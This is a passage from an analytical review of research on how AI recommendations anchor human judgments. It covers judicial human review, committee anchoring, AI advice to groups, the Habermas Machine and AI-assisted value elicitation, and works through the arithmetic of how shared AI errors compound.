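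Even a brief human review may be enough for people to see an AI-assisted decision as fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human decided alone, an algorithm decided, or a human decided after consulting an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the last arrangement as fair as a human deciding alone, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. An earlier abstract, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), explains that the researchers described the human judge's review as either thorough or brief.

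Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal human review, with little actual scrutiny, can make a flawed algorithm look fair. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 sentences wrong out of 1,000. If thorough reviewers catch 60 of the mistakes and hurried ones catch 5, the hurried court gives more than twice as many people the wrong sentence (95 against 40). If the public rates both courts as equally fair, the hurried court faces no public pressure to slow down. Participants in these experiments read about how much effort the judge had made, but real defendants seldom know how long a judge spent on their file. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator see the award that a human issued but not how closely that human read the draft.

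The participants may have had sensible reasons for their ratings. They may have thought that fairness requires someone answerable for the decision, and a judge who signs after a minute's reading is still answerable. They may also have assumed that even a quick look would catch the worst mistakes, or that human judges are often in a hurry anyway. But none of these reasons makes the algorithm's recommendation more accurate or gives the defendant a hearing from someone who has thought about the case. The ratings measure whether a procedure appears fair to onlookers, which is only part of its legitimacy.

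The human reviewer closed the gap completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier abstract reports that Black participants already saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts. One possible explanation for both findings is that people who have less confidence in human judges are less reassured by adding one. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle that, but they suggest that a court could win over most of the public with nominal oversight and still fail to persuade some of the people it most needs to convince.

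Giving reasons can have a similar effect to adding a human. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official decisions about moving a refugee to another city, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student to a master's course. Either a human or an automated system had made the decision, and the letter gave one of several kinds of explanation or none at all. Their regression estimates show how much each explanation raised the fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with no explanation:

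| Explanation in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations", with no detail | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have led to a different result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this applicant got this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Explanations about the particular case helped most, especially when the decision was automated, and they cut the gap between human and automated decisions by more than half. An applicant can reasonably think better of a refusal after learning that the nurseries they chose are full. But ratings also rose when the explanation said only that the office had applied the regulations, which is true of any lawful decision and teaches the applicant nothing. In the footbridge experiment, Krügel and colleagues' participants found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they followed it about equally with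 or without them. Together, these results suggest that reasons can make a decision look better even where they don't make people more likely to follow it.

Henning and Langenbach also asked separately how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated. The answers correlated at 0.88, so people who rated one highly usually rated the other highly too. This makes it hard to be sure that someone who rates a procedure as fair is judging the procedure at all. It also gives an AI proposal another way to gain normative force. If the arbitrator approves the AI's proposed 18,000 and the parties regard the process as fair, they may conclude that the sum is fair too, without working out what the builder deserves.

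## Whether discussion in a committee corrects the pull of an AI proposal

People usually hope that a committee will expose a bad proposal because its members know and notice different things. Suppose a panel of three arbitrators hears the kitchen dispute, and the AI's proposed figure of 18,000 leaves out a signed order for extra work. If each arbitrator working alone has a 30 percent chance of noticing the omission, the chance that at least one notices is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³), and that arbitrator can show the document to the others.

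But all three arbitrators may see the figure before anyone speaks. Suppose it makes the case look settled, so each reads the file less carefully and has only a 10 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of them notices then falls to 27 percent, which is lower than the chance for a single arbitrator who never saw the figure.

A compromise also cannot remove a pull that everybody shares. Suppose the arbitrators would have awarded 21,000, 24,000 and 27,000 on their own, and each moves a third of the way toward the AI's proposal of 18,000. Their figures become 20,000, 22,000 and 24,000, so the middle one falls by 2,000. The gap between the highest and lowest also shrinks from 6,000 to 4,000, which gives the arbitrators less reason to question one another.

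### Anchors in groups

Psychologists tested groups with ordinary anchors before anyone tested them with AI. In three experiments reported in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018) found that cooperative groups anchor. The anchor quickly influenced members' own preferences, and the researchers found no evidence that it worked by distorting which information members shared. Groups anchored less when they had to account for how they reached their decision, or when their members were competing.

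Whether discussion reduces anchoring also depends on the kind of question. Meub and Proeger (2016), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, compared individuals with groups on questions of fact, probability and price. *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), an outline of an earlier version, reports that the groups had three members and answered five questions of each kind. Meub and Proeger measured anchoring by dividing the gap between answers after high and low anchors by the gap between the anchors, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that people copied the anchor. Groups scored 0.34 overall and individuals 0.52. Groups did better on questions of fact but anchored as much as individuals on probabilities and prices.

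One likely reason is that a member who knows a fact can often convince the others. An arbitrator who finds the signed order can show it to the others, but has no similar document to prove how much a builder should lose for rudeness.

Discussion may reduce the bias a little even when it doesn't remove it. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people made decisions alone, then in a group, then alone again. The groups anchored much as individuals did, but discussion let people move further from the anchor than they had before the group met. Some might have done so anyway after thinking about the question a second time.

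Trust between members could also matter, but the main study of it is hard to rely on. Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, asked 264 students to say whose competence they trusted. They then had 140 of the students estimate quantities alone and put the rest into 31 groups of four. They conclude that anchors swayed groups whose members all trusted one person more than they swayed individuals, but their published averages suggest otherwise. The scores below rank the estimates from 0 to 100 against the answers of people who saw no anchor.

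| Who answered | Score after a low anchor | Score after a high anchor | Gap | Published index of anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28.3 | 73.6 | 45 | 51.0 |
| Groups where everyone trusted everyone | 26.7 | 76.7 | 50 | 51.7 |
| Groups where all trusted one member | 40.1 | 75.8 | 36 | 59.1 |
| Groups where nobody trusted anybody | 40.1 | 69.2 | 29 | 54.3 |

The published index appears to average the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other, so it measures how high the estimates were rather than how far apart the anchors pulled them. Subtracting the scores reverses the published result, and the groups with the most mutual trust show the most anchoring. This is also weak evidence, because there were only about five groups of each type for each anchor.

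### Why the first speaker counts for more

A committee can give an early opinion too much weight even if every member responds sensibly to every speech. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) model a group that has to agree on a number. Members speak in the same order each round. After each speech, everyone else moves halfway toward the speaker's current figure. This seems fair if the members consider each other equally reliable. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that the group reaches a consensus in which the first speaker's original figure has the most weight, the second speaker's the next most, and so on.

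In a group of three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. By the time the second member speaks, that member has already moved halfway toward the first, so half of the second announcement repeats the first one. Suppose the arbitrators favour 18,000, 24,000 and 27,000 and speak in that order. They settle on:

(4 × 18,000 + 2 × 24,000 + 1 × 27,000) / 7 = 21,000

If they spoke in the reverse order, they would settle on about 24,900. The plain average is 23,000. In larger groups, the first speaker's weight falls toward one half but never below it.

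The effect doesn't depend on the first speaker being an expert. In simulations where members differed in reliability, it appeared even when everyone else was more reliable than the first speaker. But in the model, members treat each announcement as new information, although it partly repeats earlier ones. Someone who kept track of who had influenced whom would discount the repetition. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad describe their members as "(boundedly) rational". They also report that an intensive search found no established empirical evidence for this particular effect.

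Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, find something similar in simulated groups whose members rank three options instead of choosing a number. Each member who hears a ranking shifts to one between it and their own, and a majority vote on each pair of options gives the final ranking. In 54 percent of groups of three, the final ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's. For members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence, the figure was 25 percent. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35 to 37 percent for the first speaker and about 8 percent for those other members.

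Speaking first gives a member less influence when members are stubborn. It brought the outcome closer to the member's original ranking by 21.7 percent of the greatest possible distance, but by only 4.7 percent when members gave their own views at least as much weight as the speaker's. The model also leaves out the exchange of reasons, which is how a real panel would discover the overlooked order. Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that if members did exchange reasons, the first ones given would have extra weight, but they haven't tested this.

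An AI system's figure, unlike a human first speaker's, usually stays the same while the others talk, which changes what the halfway rule implies about timing. Suppose the arbitrators would agree on 24,000 without the AI. If they see its figure of 18,000 first, each moves halfway toward it, and their discussion ends at 21,000. If they agree on 24,000 before seeing the AI's figure, they then move halfway toward it and also end at 21,000. So the order matters only if it changes how far people move or what they notice. It may well do both, since people who have already worked out their own reasons may find it easier to resist the AI's figure.

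### Groups that receive AI advice

The closest test of an AI proposal in a group discussion is *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The study asked 326 American online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The AI's predictions came from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have used. After nine practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed the same kind of cases in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone saw the AI's prediction before deciding, and in the chatroom it was also the first message.

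| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made a correct final prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more than individuals did, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The groups were slightly more accurate, but that could easily be chance. Combining votes alone doesn't seem to explain why they followed the AI more. If three people each had an independent 53 percent chance of agreeing with a wrong prediction, a majority of them would agree with it only about 54 percent of the time.

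A possible explanation appears in the chat logs, where many groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the AI, and some then spent the whole discussion on whether its prediction was reasonable. Other groups used the prediction to break a deadlock. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The prediction served as a focal point, as a mediator's figure did in Schelling's questionnaires. Groups had to agree before they could move on, which encouraged this use of the prediction.

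The evidence that the prediction shifted the burden of justification is weaker. Some members gave reasons for disagreeing with the AI, but others gave reasons for agreeing with it, and some groups never mentioned it.

Discussion did bring one benefit, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. Other measures of fairness showed no clear difference between individuals and groups. Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied less on the AI when their members differed more in how they judged risk, but these groups weren't more accurate. The experiment had no groups without AI, so it can't show how often groups would have made the same predictions on their own.

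Natali (2026) reports the opposite pattern with logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot. The AI improved performance, especially among weaker participants, but groups appeared to rely on it less than individuals did. The tasks may explain the difference, since a member who solves a logic puzzle can show the others each step, but members of a chatroom cannot prove how a defendant will behave. Meub and Proeger's groups likewise had an advantage only on questions of fact.

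Explanations might help a group challenge an AI system, but Naiseh (2024) points out that researchers have mostly studied them with one person at a time. *Better Together?* (2024) is an exception. Novices read a mock newspaper article about a use of AI and recorded their own view on whether to deploy the system. They then studied explanations of the system, and each group had ten minutes to reach a joint decision. The AI did not advise them on that decision, so the study is about how groups come to understand an AI system, not whether they can resist its proposals.

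### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can also resist good proposals. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. They took turns proposing trades, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional AI help:

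| AI role | When it acted |
|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a trade before the player proposed one |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own proposal before it went out |
| Delegate | Proposed the trade itself |

Forty-four percent of players liked the adviser best, compared with 19 percent for the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them, whether the AI's input came before or after they had formed a proposal.

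Like the bail judges' overrides, these changes tended to make matters worse. But the experiment is less informative about committees, because each player received private help, knew what the chips were worth to them and played for their own gain. A committee that reads one shared draft has none of these protections. The finding fits that of de Wilde and colleagues, whose groups anchored less when members competed.

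### Reflection without a proposal

If anchors influence members before they speak, the best time to intervene may be just before the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI that asked questions at that stage without proposing anything. Their 1,173 American participants read a neutral summary of one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They gave an initial opinion, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities.

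Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

The researchers scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their claims, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they tried to find common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored modestly higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected in writing (d = 0.27). If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that a random chatbot group would beat a random video group about 59 percent of the time. The improvement was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

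The questions and the scores came from the same language model, so the scores might be biased towards people who had picked up its way of talking, although the researchers checked them against another model and a sample of human judgments. The scores also measure how people argued, not whether they reached a better conclusion.

In Li and colleagues' study, participants who talked to the chatbot changed their opinions after reflecting, before they met their group. In the other two conditions, opinions changed after the discussion. The earlier change could mean that the chatbot users had thought the issue through and arrived with views of their own. But a chatbot can also steer people through its choice of questions, even if its instructions require neutrality. The study didn't give the groups a bad proposal to resist, so we don't know whether this kind of reflection would have protected them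 from one.

AI can also argue against the group instead of making a proposal. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, 2025) tried this with 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. It examined whether people felt safe, spoke up and were satisfied, so it leaves the same gap.

### When a committee is likely to help

Palombi and colleagues tested students, while Chiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues recruited online workers who didn't know one another and would never have to live with the decision. None of these experiments involved a working hiring panel, grant committee, medical board or ethics committee. The closest to a grant committee is a study Wright describes, in which experienced evaluators judged innovation proposals. They became particularly likely to follow the AI when it gave written reasons for rejecting an idea. An independent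 expert panel thought some of those ideas should go forward. Wright doesn't mention any discussion among the evaluators, so we can't tell from this account whether a meeting would have saved those ideas.

For now, the best reason to expect a committee to correct an AI proposal is that a member can demonstrate the mistake. If the AI has misread an applicant's budget, for example, a grant panel will probably correct the error if someone has the budget open. Correction should be more likely still if members wrote down their own assessments before seeing the AI's, because they then bring different views to the discussion. This last point is inferred from how early anchors work, since none of these experiments directly tested the effect of writing assessments first in a group with a shared AI proposal.

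Accountability can weaken or strengthen the pull of an AI proposal, depending on who has to explain what. The groups in de Wilde and colleagues' experiments anchored less when they had to account for their whole decision process. If a committee required reasons only for departures from a recommendation, as New Jersey does of its judges, dissent would be harder. Requiring reasons for every decision, including a decision to follow the AI, would make both choices equally demanding.

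Discussion is more likely to spread the pull of an AI proposal when members all see the proposal first, want to agree and cannot prove one another wrong. An ethics committee deciding which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed could easily meet all three conditions. If the committee splits evenly and the AI has already named a patient, members may choose that patient just to finish the meeting. Colleagues who later read that the decision was unanimous would not know that half the members had first favoured the other patient.

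## What this means for eliciting and aggregating human values with AI

Governments and AI developers want to know what thousands of people value. Value elicitation means finding this out by asking, interviewing or observing people. Value aggregation means combining the results into one statement, ranking or rule. AI systems now help with both, so an AI proposal can influence what individuals say they value and what somebody later reports as the group's view.

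### When asking creates the answer

Survey researchers ran into this problem decades before language models existed. Economists wanted to know what river scenery was worth to people. Nobody sells it, so they asked people using a method called the bidding game. An interviewer names a starting amount and raises it until the respondent refuses to pay, or, if the respondent refuses the starting amount, lowers it until they accept. The final amount is taken as the scenery's value to that person, so the starting amount shouldn't matter.

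The starting amount did affect final bids in the surveys analysed in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games* (Boyle, Bishop and Welsh, 1984). In one survey, 188 boaters and canoeists answered questions about the scenery along the Wisconsin River, with bidding that started at a random amount between 10 and 120 dollars. Each extra dollar at the start added about 32 cents to the final bid, so starting at 120 dollars instead of 10 would raise it by about 35 dollars. In a survey about a special deer hunt, each extra dollar added 15 cents. *A Note On The Existence Of Starting Point Bias*, by Samples, reports that varying the starting value from 1 to 8,000 dollars consistently changed the average final bid.

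Boyle and colleagues think that people treat the starting amount as a hint about what is reasonable because they aren't used to putting a price on scenery. When other hunters could actually buy a permit, the starting amount had no detectable effect. That suggests people are less swayed by a suggested figure when a mistake would cost them money. But someone who tells an AI developer how a chatbot should handle questions about abortion loses nothing by answering carelessly.

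Real purchases don't always protect people, either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product. A random draw decided whether a student bought a product and which of the two answers counted. The table shows the average amounts named by the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

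| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest, although a social security number contains no information about wine. With only about 11 students in each fifth, the size of the effect is uncertain. But both groups valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, as did more than 95 percent of all students, so an economist who saw only one group would have noticed nothing unusual.

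Unfamiliarity with the product can't fully explain such results. In another experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched sound and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Before answering, some considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others 50 cents. The first group asked for an average of 40 cents and the second for 60, so a 40-cent difference between the anchors led to a 20-cent difference between the average answers, even though everyone had just heard the sound.

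### Why orderly answers are weak evidence

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary buyer who has no exact prices in mind, but would pay somewhere between 5 and 30 dollars for an average wine and between 10 and 50 for a rare one. When asked whether the average bottle is worth 25 dollars, the buyer could answer either way but happens to say yes. The rare bottle must then be worth more than 25, and every later price has to be consistent with the earlier answers. The later answers are consistent because the buyer remembers the first one, not because the buyer already knew what the wine was worth.

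The same thing could happen when an AI system asks about values. Suppose it asks what risk of harm should make a chatbot refuse a request, and suggests 5 percent for minor harms. A person with no firm view accepts, and then sensibly chooses 1 percent for serious harms and 10 percent for trivial ones. If the system had suggested 20 percent for minor harms, the person might have chosen 5 percent for serious harms and 40 percent for trivial ones. Either set of answers would pass a test of consistency, and the person might repeat it a week later. To measure the suggestion's effect, researchers would have to vary it at random, as Boyle and colleagues varied their starting bids.

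The students agreed about which product was better, which suggests that an arbitrary anchor may distort rankings less than amounts. However, almost anyone can see that a highly rated wine should cost more than a lower-rated one. It is harder to judge whether privacy matters more than safety, and people may have no settled ranking of the two before they see an anchor.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

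The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known system for aggregating opinions with AI. It asks people to rank texts instead of naming amounts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their experiments, in which more than 5,000 people in Britain took part, usually in groups of five.

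Suppose a group is considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to privately write a short opinion before seeing anyone else's view or any text from the AI. A language model then reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate "group statements". A smaller model, called a reward model, estimates how much each member would agree with each statement. The system turns these estimates into a predicted ranking for each member and holds a simulated election.

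The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements in pairs. A statement that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote wins, and a further rule covers cases where no statement does. The method also stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer any of three nearly identical statements to a fourth, and two members prefer the fourth. If everybody voted only for a favourite, the three might each pick a different version, and the fourth would win with two votes to one for each of the others. Under the Schulze method the fourth would lose, because each of the similar statements beats it by three votes to two.

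The system repeats the procedure to produce several statements, and this time the members rank them themselves. They then write private critiques of the winner. The language model uses the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised statements, which go through the same steps. Finally, the members choose between the initial winner and the winning revision.

Members preferred the AI's statements to those written by paid human mediators 56 percent of the time. They preferred the revised statement to the initial one in about two-thirds of cases. In a separate experiment, members ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so they didn't prefer the revised statement merely because it came last. The critiques also moved the statements toward minority views. Minorities made up about 29 percent of the groups, on average, and their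 views had a weight of 29 percent in the initial statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

### Where the draft can act as an anchor

Having people write their opinions first is a safeguard, but the AI still determines which statements they can vote on, and no voting method can choose a statement the AI didn't write. If each statement independently has a 5 percent chance of expressing a given compromise, there is a 44 percent chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of the 16 contains it. If each has only a 1 percent chance, the probability that the compromise is missing rises to 85 percent.

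The predicted rankings determine which candidate statements people see. The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, so it may misjudge someone who uses familiar words to express an unusual view. When the members rank the statements themselves, they can correct mistakes only among the ones they are shown. The simulated election is largely hidden, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that it contributed most to the high levels of endorsement.

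Any normative force the draft has is most likely to show up in members' critiques. Members who might have written about the issue itself respond to the draft instead. If the draft treats a higher voting age as the exception, members who oppose lowering the age have to justify that exception. Writing critiques privately keeps members from influencing one another directly, but the same draft can still influence them all. Tessler and colleagues published many opinions and critiques, which researchers could check for this shift in the burden of justification.

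*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections to the goal itself. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of where they disagree, without sharing all of its views. If so, a high endorsement rate shows only that people accept the statement as a summary, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a list of what they value.

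### Testing whether bias in the AI changed opinions

In one set of experiments with the Habermas Machine, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent after mediation. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the mediation, not just exposure to other views, brought people together. But the mediated groups may have converged simply because only they had a single text to converge on. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so a shared draft may have this effect whoever writes it.

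Different groups often moved in the same direction, which is more worrying. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of Britain, every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 percent. Good arguments could cause this, but so could a mediator that leaned the same way in every group. According to the 2024 paper's summary, the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

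The test behind that sentence is indirect. The researchers used a program to convert texts into points in space, and measured where each text lay on a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". They counted a group statement as leaning toward "agree" if it lay on that side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether more people moved toward "agree" in groups that received a larger share of such statements. The estimated slope was 0.11 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

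That slope has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so the true value could be zero or as high as 0.26. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, as their descriptions imply, raising the share of "agree" statements from 50 to 70 percent would move only about 2 percent of people, or 5 percent at the upper limit. But if every statement leaned toward "agree", the upper limit would be 13 percent, nearly as large as the shift on prisons. The measure is also noisy. For individual opinions, a text's position on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in people's ratings, and this kind of noise usually makes a slope look flatter than it is.

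The test also misses some kinds of bias. A statement can sit exactly at the median and still steer people by giving the best reason for one side and a weak one for the other. The leanings also weren't assigned at random, so a group whose members were already having second thoughts may have written opinions that led the AI to a different draft. "We found no evidence of bias" would be a fair summary of the result, and the body of the paper comes close to that wording, but the result doesn't rule out bias.

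In a better test, the system would write two defensible first drafts from each group's opinions, one leaning toward each side, and researchers would randomly choose which one to show the group. After the critiques and revision, they would compare the final statements and ask everyone for a private rating. If the two drafts differed by 20 points on a 100-point scale and the final statements differed by 4, a fifth of the draft's lean would have survived. Comparing the private ratings would show whether the draft had also changed people's opinions or only the text they were willing to sign.

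Such an experiment is feasible. If final statements typically vary by 15 points for other reasons, about 440 discussions would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Tessler and colleagues' three main experiments included 1,047. Asking participants again a few weeks later would show whether any shift lasts, as the moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues found largely did.

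### AI representatives and interviewers

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent takes part in deliberations on a user's behalf. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes and regularly looks for new topics. If it judges that it has enough information, it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add a statement of its own, all without asking the user. Users can edit or withdraw any of this afterwards.

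An opinion that stands unless the user objects is a default in the strict sense. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had ever revised one, although a weekly email pointed out the opinion most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the rest may have been satisfied with what the agent wrote, while others may never have looked, like the employees who kept their pension plan's default contribution. Both groups leave their opinions unrevised, so the low revision rate shouldn't count as evidence of consent.

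The agents' opinions seem to depend heavily on the underlying models. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote alone scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, and agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Some of this similarity may reflect a shared writing style rather than a shared position, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, a user's view is unlikely to reach the group if the agent fills the gaps in its notes with what a language model usually writes.

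An AI interviewer that mostly listens seems safer. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used a voice-based AI system to interview people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work policies, such as a higher minimum wage. A script of fixed questions limited how far the AI could introduce its own opinions. Participants later voted on each proposal before they saw the AI's prediction of their position, and they could dispute the prediction. Voting first kept the prediction from influencing the vote, but the interview could still influence it, as could the wording of the proposals, which an AI model had also generated.

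In an experiment with 181 people, seeing others' predicted positions alongside recordings of their experiences increased trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions they had voted against. This is a welcome result if the outvoted participants understood why others disagreed. But the same display might also help people accept a decision that began with a slanted proposal. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary the proposals.

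A prediction about someone's values can anchor how they see themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants saw a chatbot's account of their values, drawn from casual conversations, and compared it with their answers to a questionnaire. Where the two differed, the interviewers asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot or a limitation of the AI. Sometimes it may well be a blind spot, but if a person who rated tradition 3 out of 6 sees a prediction of 5 and settles on 4, the prediction has become more accurate by changing the rating it was meant to predict.

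Even an AI system that only asks questions may make people's opinions more alike. In the self-reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, the overall change in opinion was no different for people who had talked to the chatbot, which the researchers take as a sign that it did not steer them. Yet during discussion, the gap between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, compared with 0.45 in groups that had done written reflection and 0.37 in groups that had watched an unrelated video. Better listening could explain this, but people may also have arrived having worked through the same questions in the same terms, which an average change in opinion wouldn't reveal.

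### Errors that everyone shares

When many people estimate the same quantity, their mistakes tend to cancel out, because some guess too high and others too low. An AI proposal can improve every individual estimate and still spoil this effect. In the earlier example, where a person's own estimate has a typical error of 40 and the AI's has one of 20, the best weight on the AI's figure is 0.8. If many such people all use that weight, each person's error is:

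0.2 × own error + 0.8 × AI's error

The typical error in one person's answer is √(0.2² × 40² + 0.8² × 20²) = √(64 + 256), or about 18. When we average the answers of n people, their own errors partly cancel, so the 64 shrinks to 64/n. The 256 stays because the AI's error is the same for everyone, which makes the typical error of the average √(64/n + 256).

| Number of people | Error of the average, without the AI | Error of the average, after everyone sees the AI's figure |
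|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 17.9 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 25 | 8 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 16.0 |

A panel of three arbitrators would gain from the AI's figure, but a survey of 100 people would end up with four times the error. Each of those 100 people followed the advice exactly as much as an individual should, and the harm appears only when their answers are combined.

The damaged survey would also look unusually reliable. As with the wine prices, the data would be orderly even though the starting point was arbitrary. People's answers would differ from one another by only about 8 instead of 40, so a pollster would report a margin of error of about ±1.6 around an average that is typically off by 16.

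The AI's figure can still help if it is counted only once. If the 100 people answer without it, their average has an error of 4. Adding the AI's figure afterwards, with a weight of about 4 percent, reduces this to 3.9. If each person instead consulted a different AI system, and the systems made unrelated mistakes, the average would have an error of 1.8.

Existing models seem to make similar mistakes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the original meaning. All the models shifted the opinions the posts expressed, in largely similar directions, for instance making them more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. But the models leaned the other way on atheism when asked for their own opinion, so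 a developer can't predict how a model will influence other people's texts just by questioning it. Low and colleagues similarly found that when users chose the model their agents ran on, those agents wrote opinions as alike as those from the site's agents.

Small edits can add up when people influence one another. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, everyone blends their original opinion with what they hear from others, and an AI system slightly alters what they hear. Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. People put a weight of 0.2 on their original opinion and 0.8 on what they hear, and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way toward 0.8. A single edit changes a message of 0.5 to 0.53. If everyone is equally influential, the average opinion x settles where:

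x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

This gives an x of about 0.586, so an edit of 0.03 produces a shift of nearly 0.09. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone listens to and who never changes position.

Asking more people can't remove an influence they all share, even when the question is about values and there may be no true answer to measure errors against. If 1,000 people all move their answers toward the same figure proposed by an AI, asking a million people instead will not reduce the shift in the average.

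### Training the next model on the answers

Developers train models on people's judgments, which creates a loop. The Habermas Machine is a small example. Its reward model learned from participants' rankings of statements, and its statement-writing model learned from statements participants had rated highly. The researchers improved both models over successive rounds, so later versions learned partly from people's reactions to statements earlier versions had written.

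Whether such a loop amplifies a bias depends on a few conditions. Suppose an AI system's position is 10 points above the public's average. People move 39 percent of the way toward it when they answer, and the next system adopts their average answer as its position. That system starts 3.9 points above the public's average, and the one after it starts 1.5 points above. In this case the loop corrects itself, because people still give weight to their own opinions each time they answer.

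Suppose each round of training adds a new 2-point lean, perhaps because raters like confident prose and confident prose favours one side. Or suppose people don't return to their old opinions. Lyu and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of a moral shift remained after two weeks, so the last two rows assume that people permanently keep three-quarters of each move.

| Do people keep part of each shift? | Lean added by each round of training | What happens in the long run |
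|---|---|---|
| No | None | The AI returns to the public's original average |
| No | 2 points | The AI stays about 3.3 points above it |
| Yes | None | The AI and the public both settle about 3.2 points above it |
| Yes | 2 points | Both keep rising, by about 0.65 points a round |

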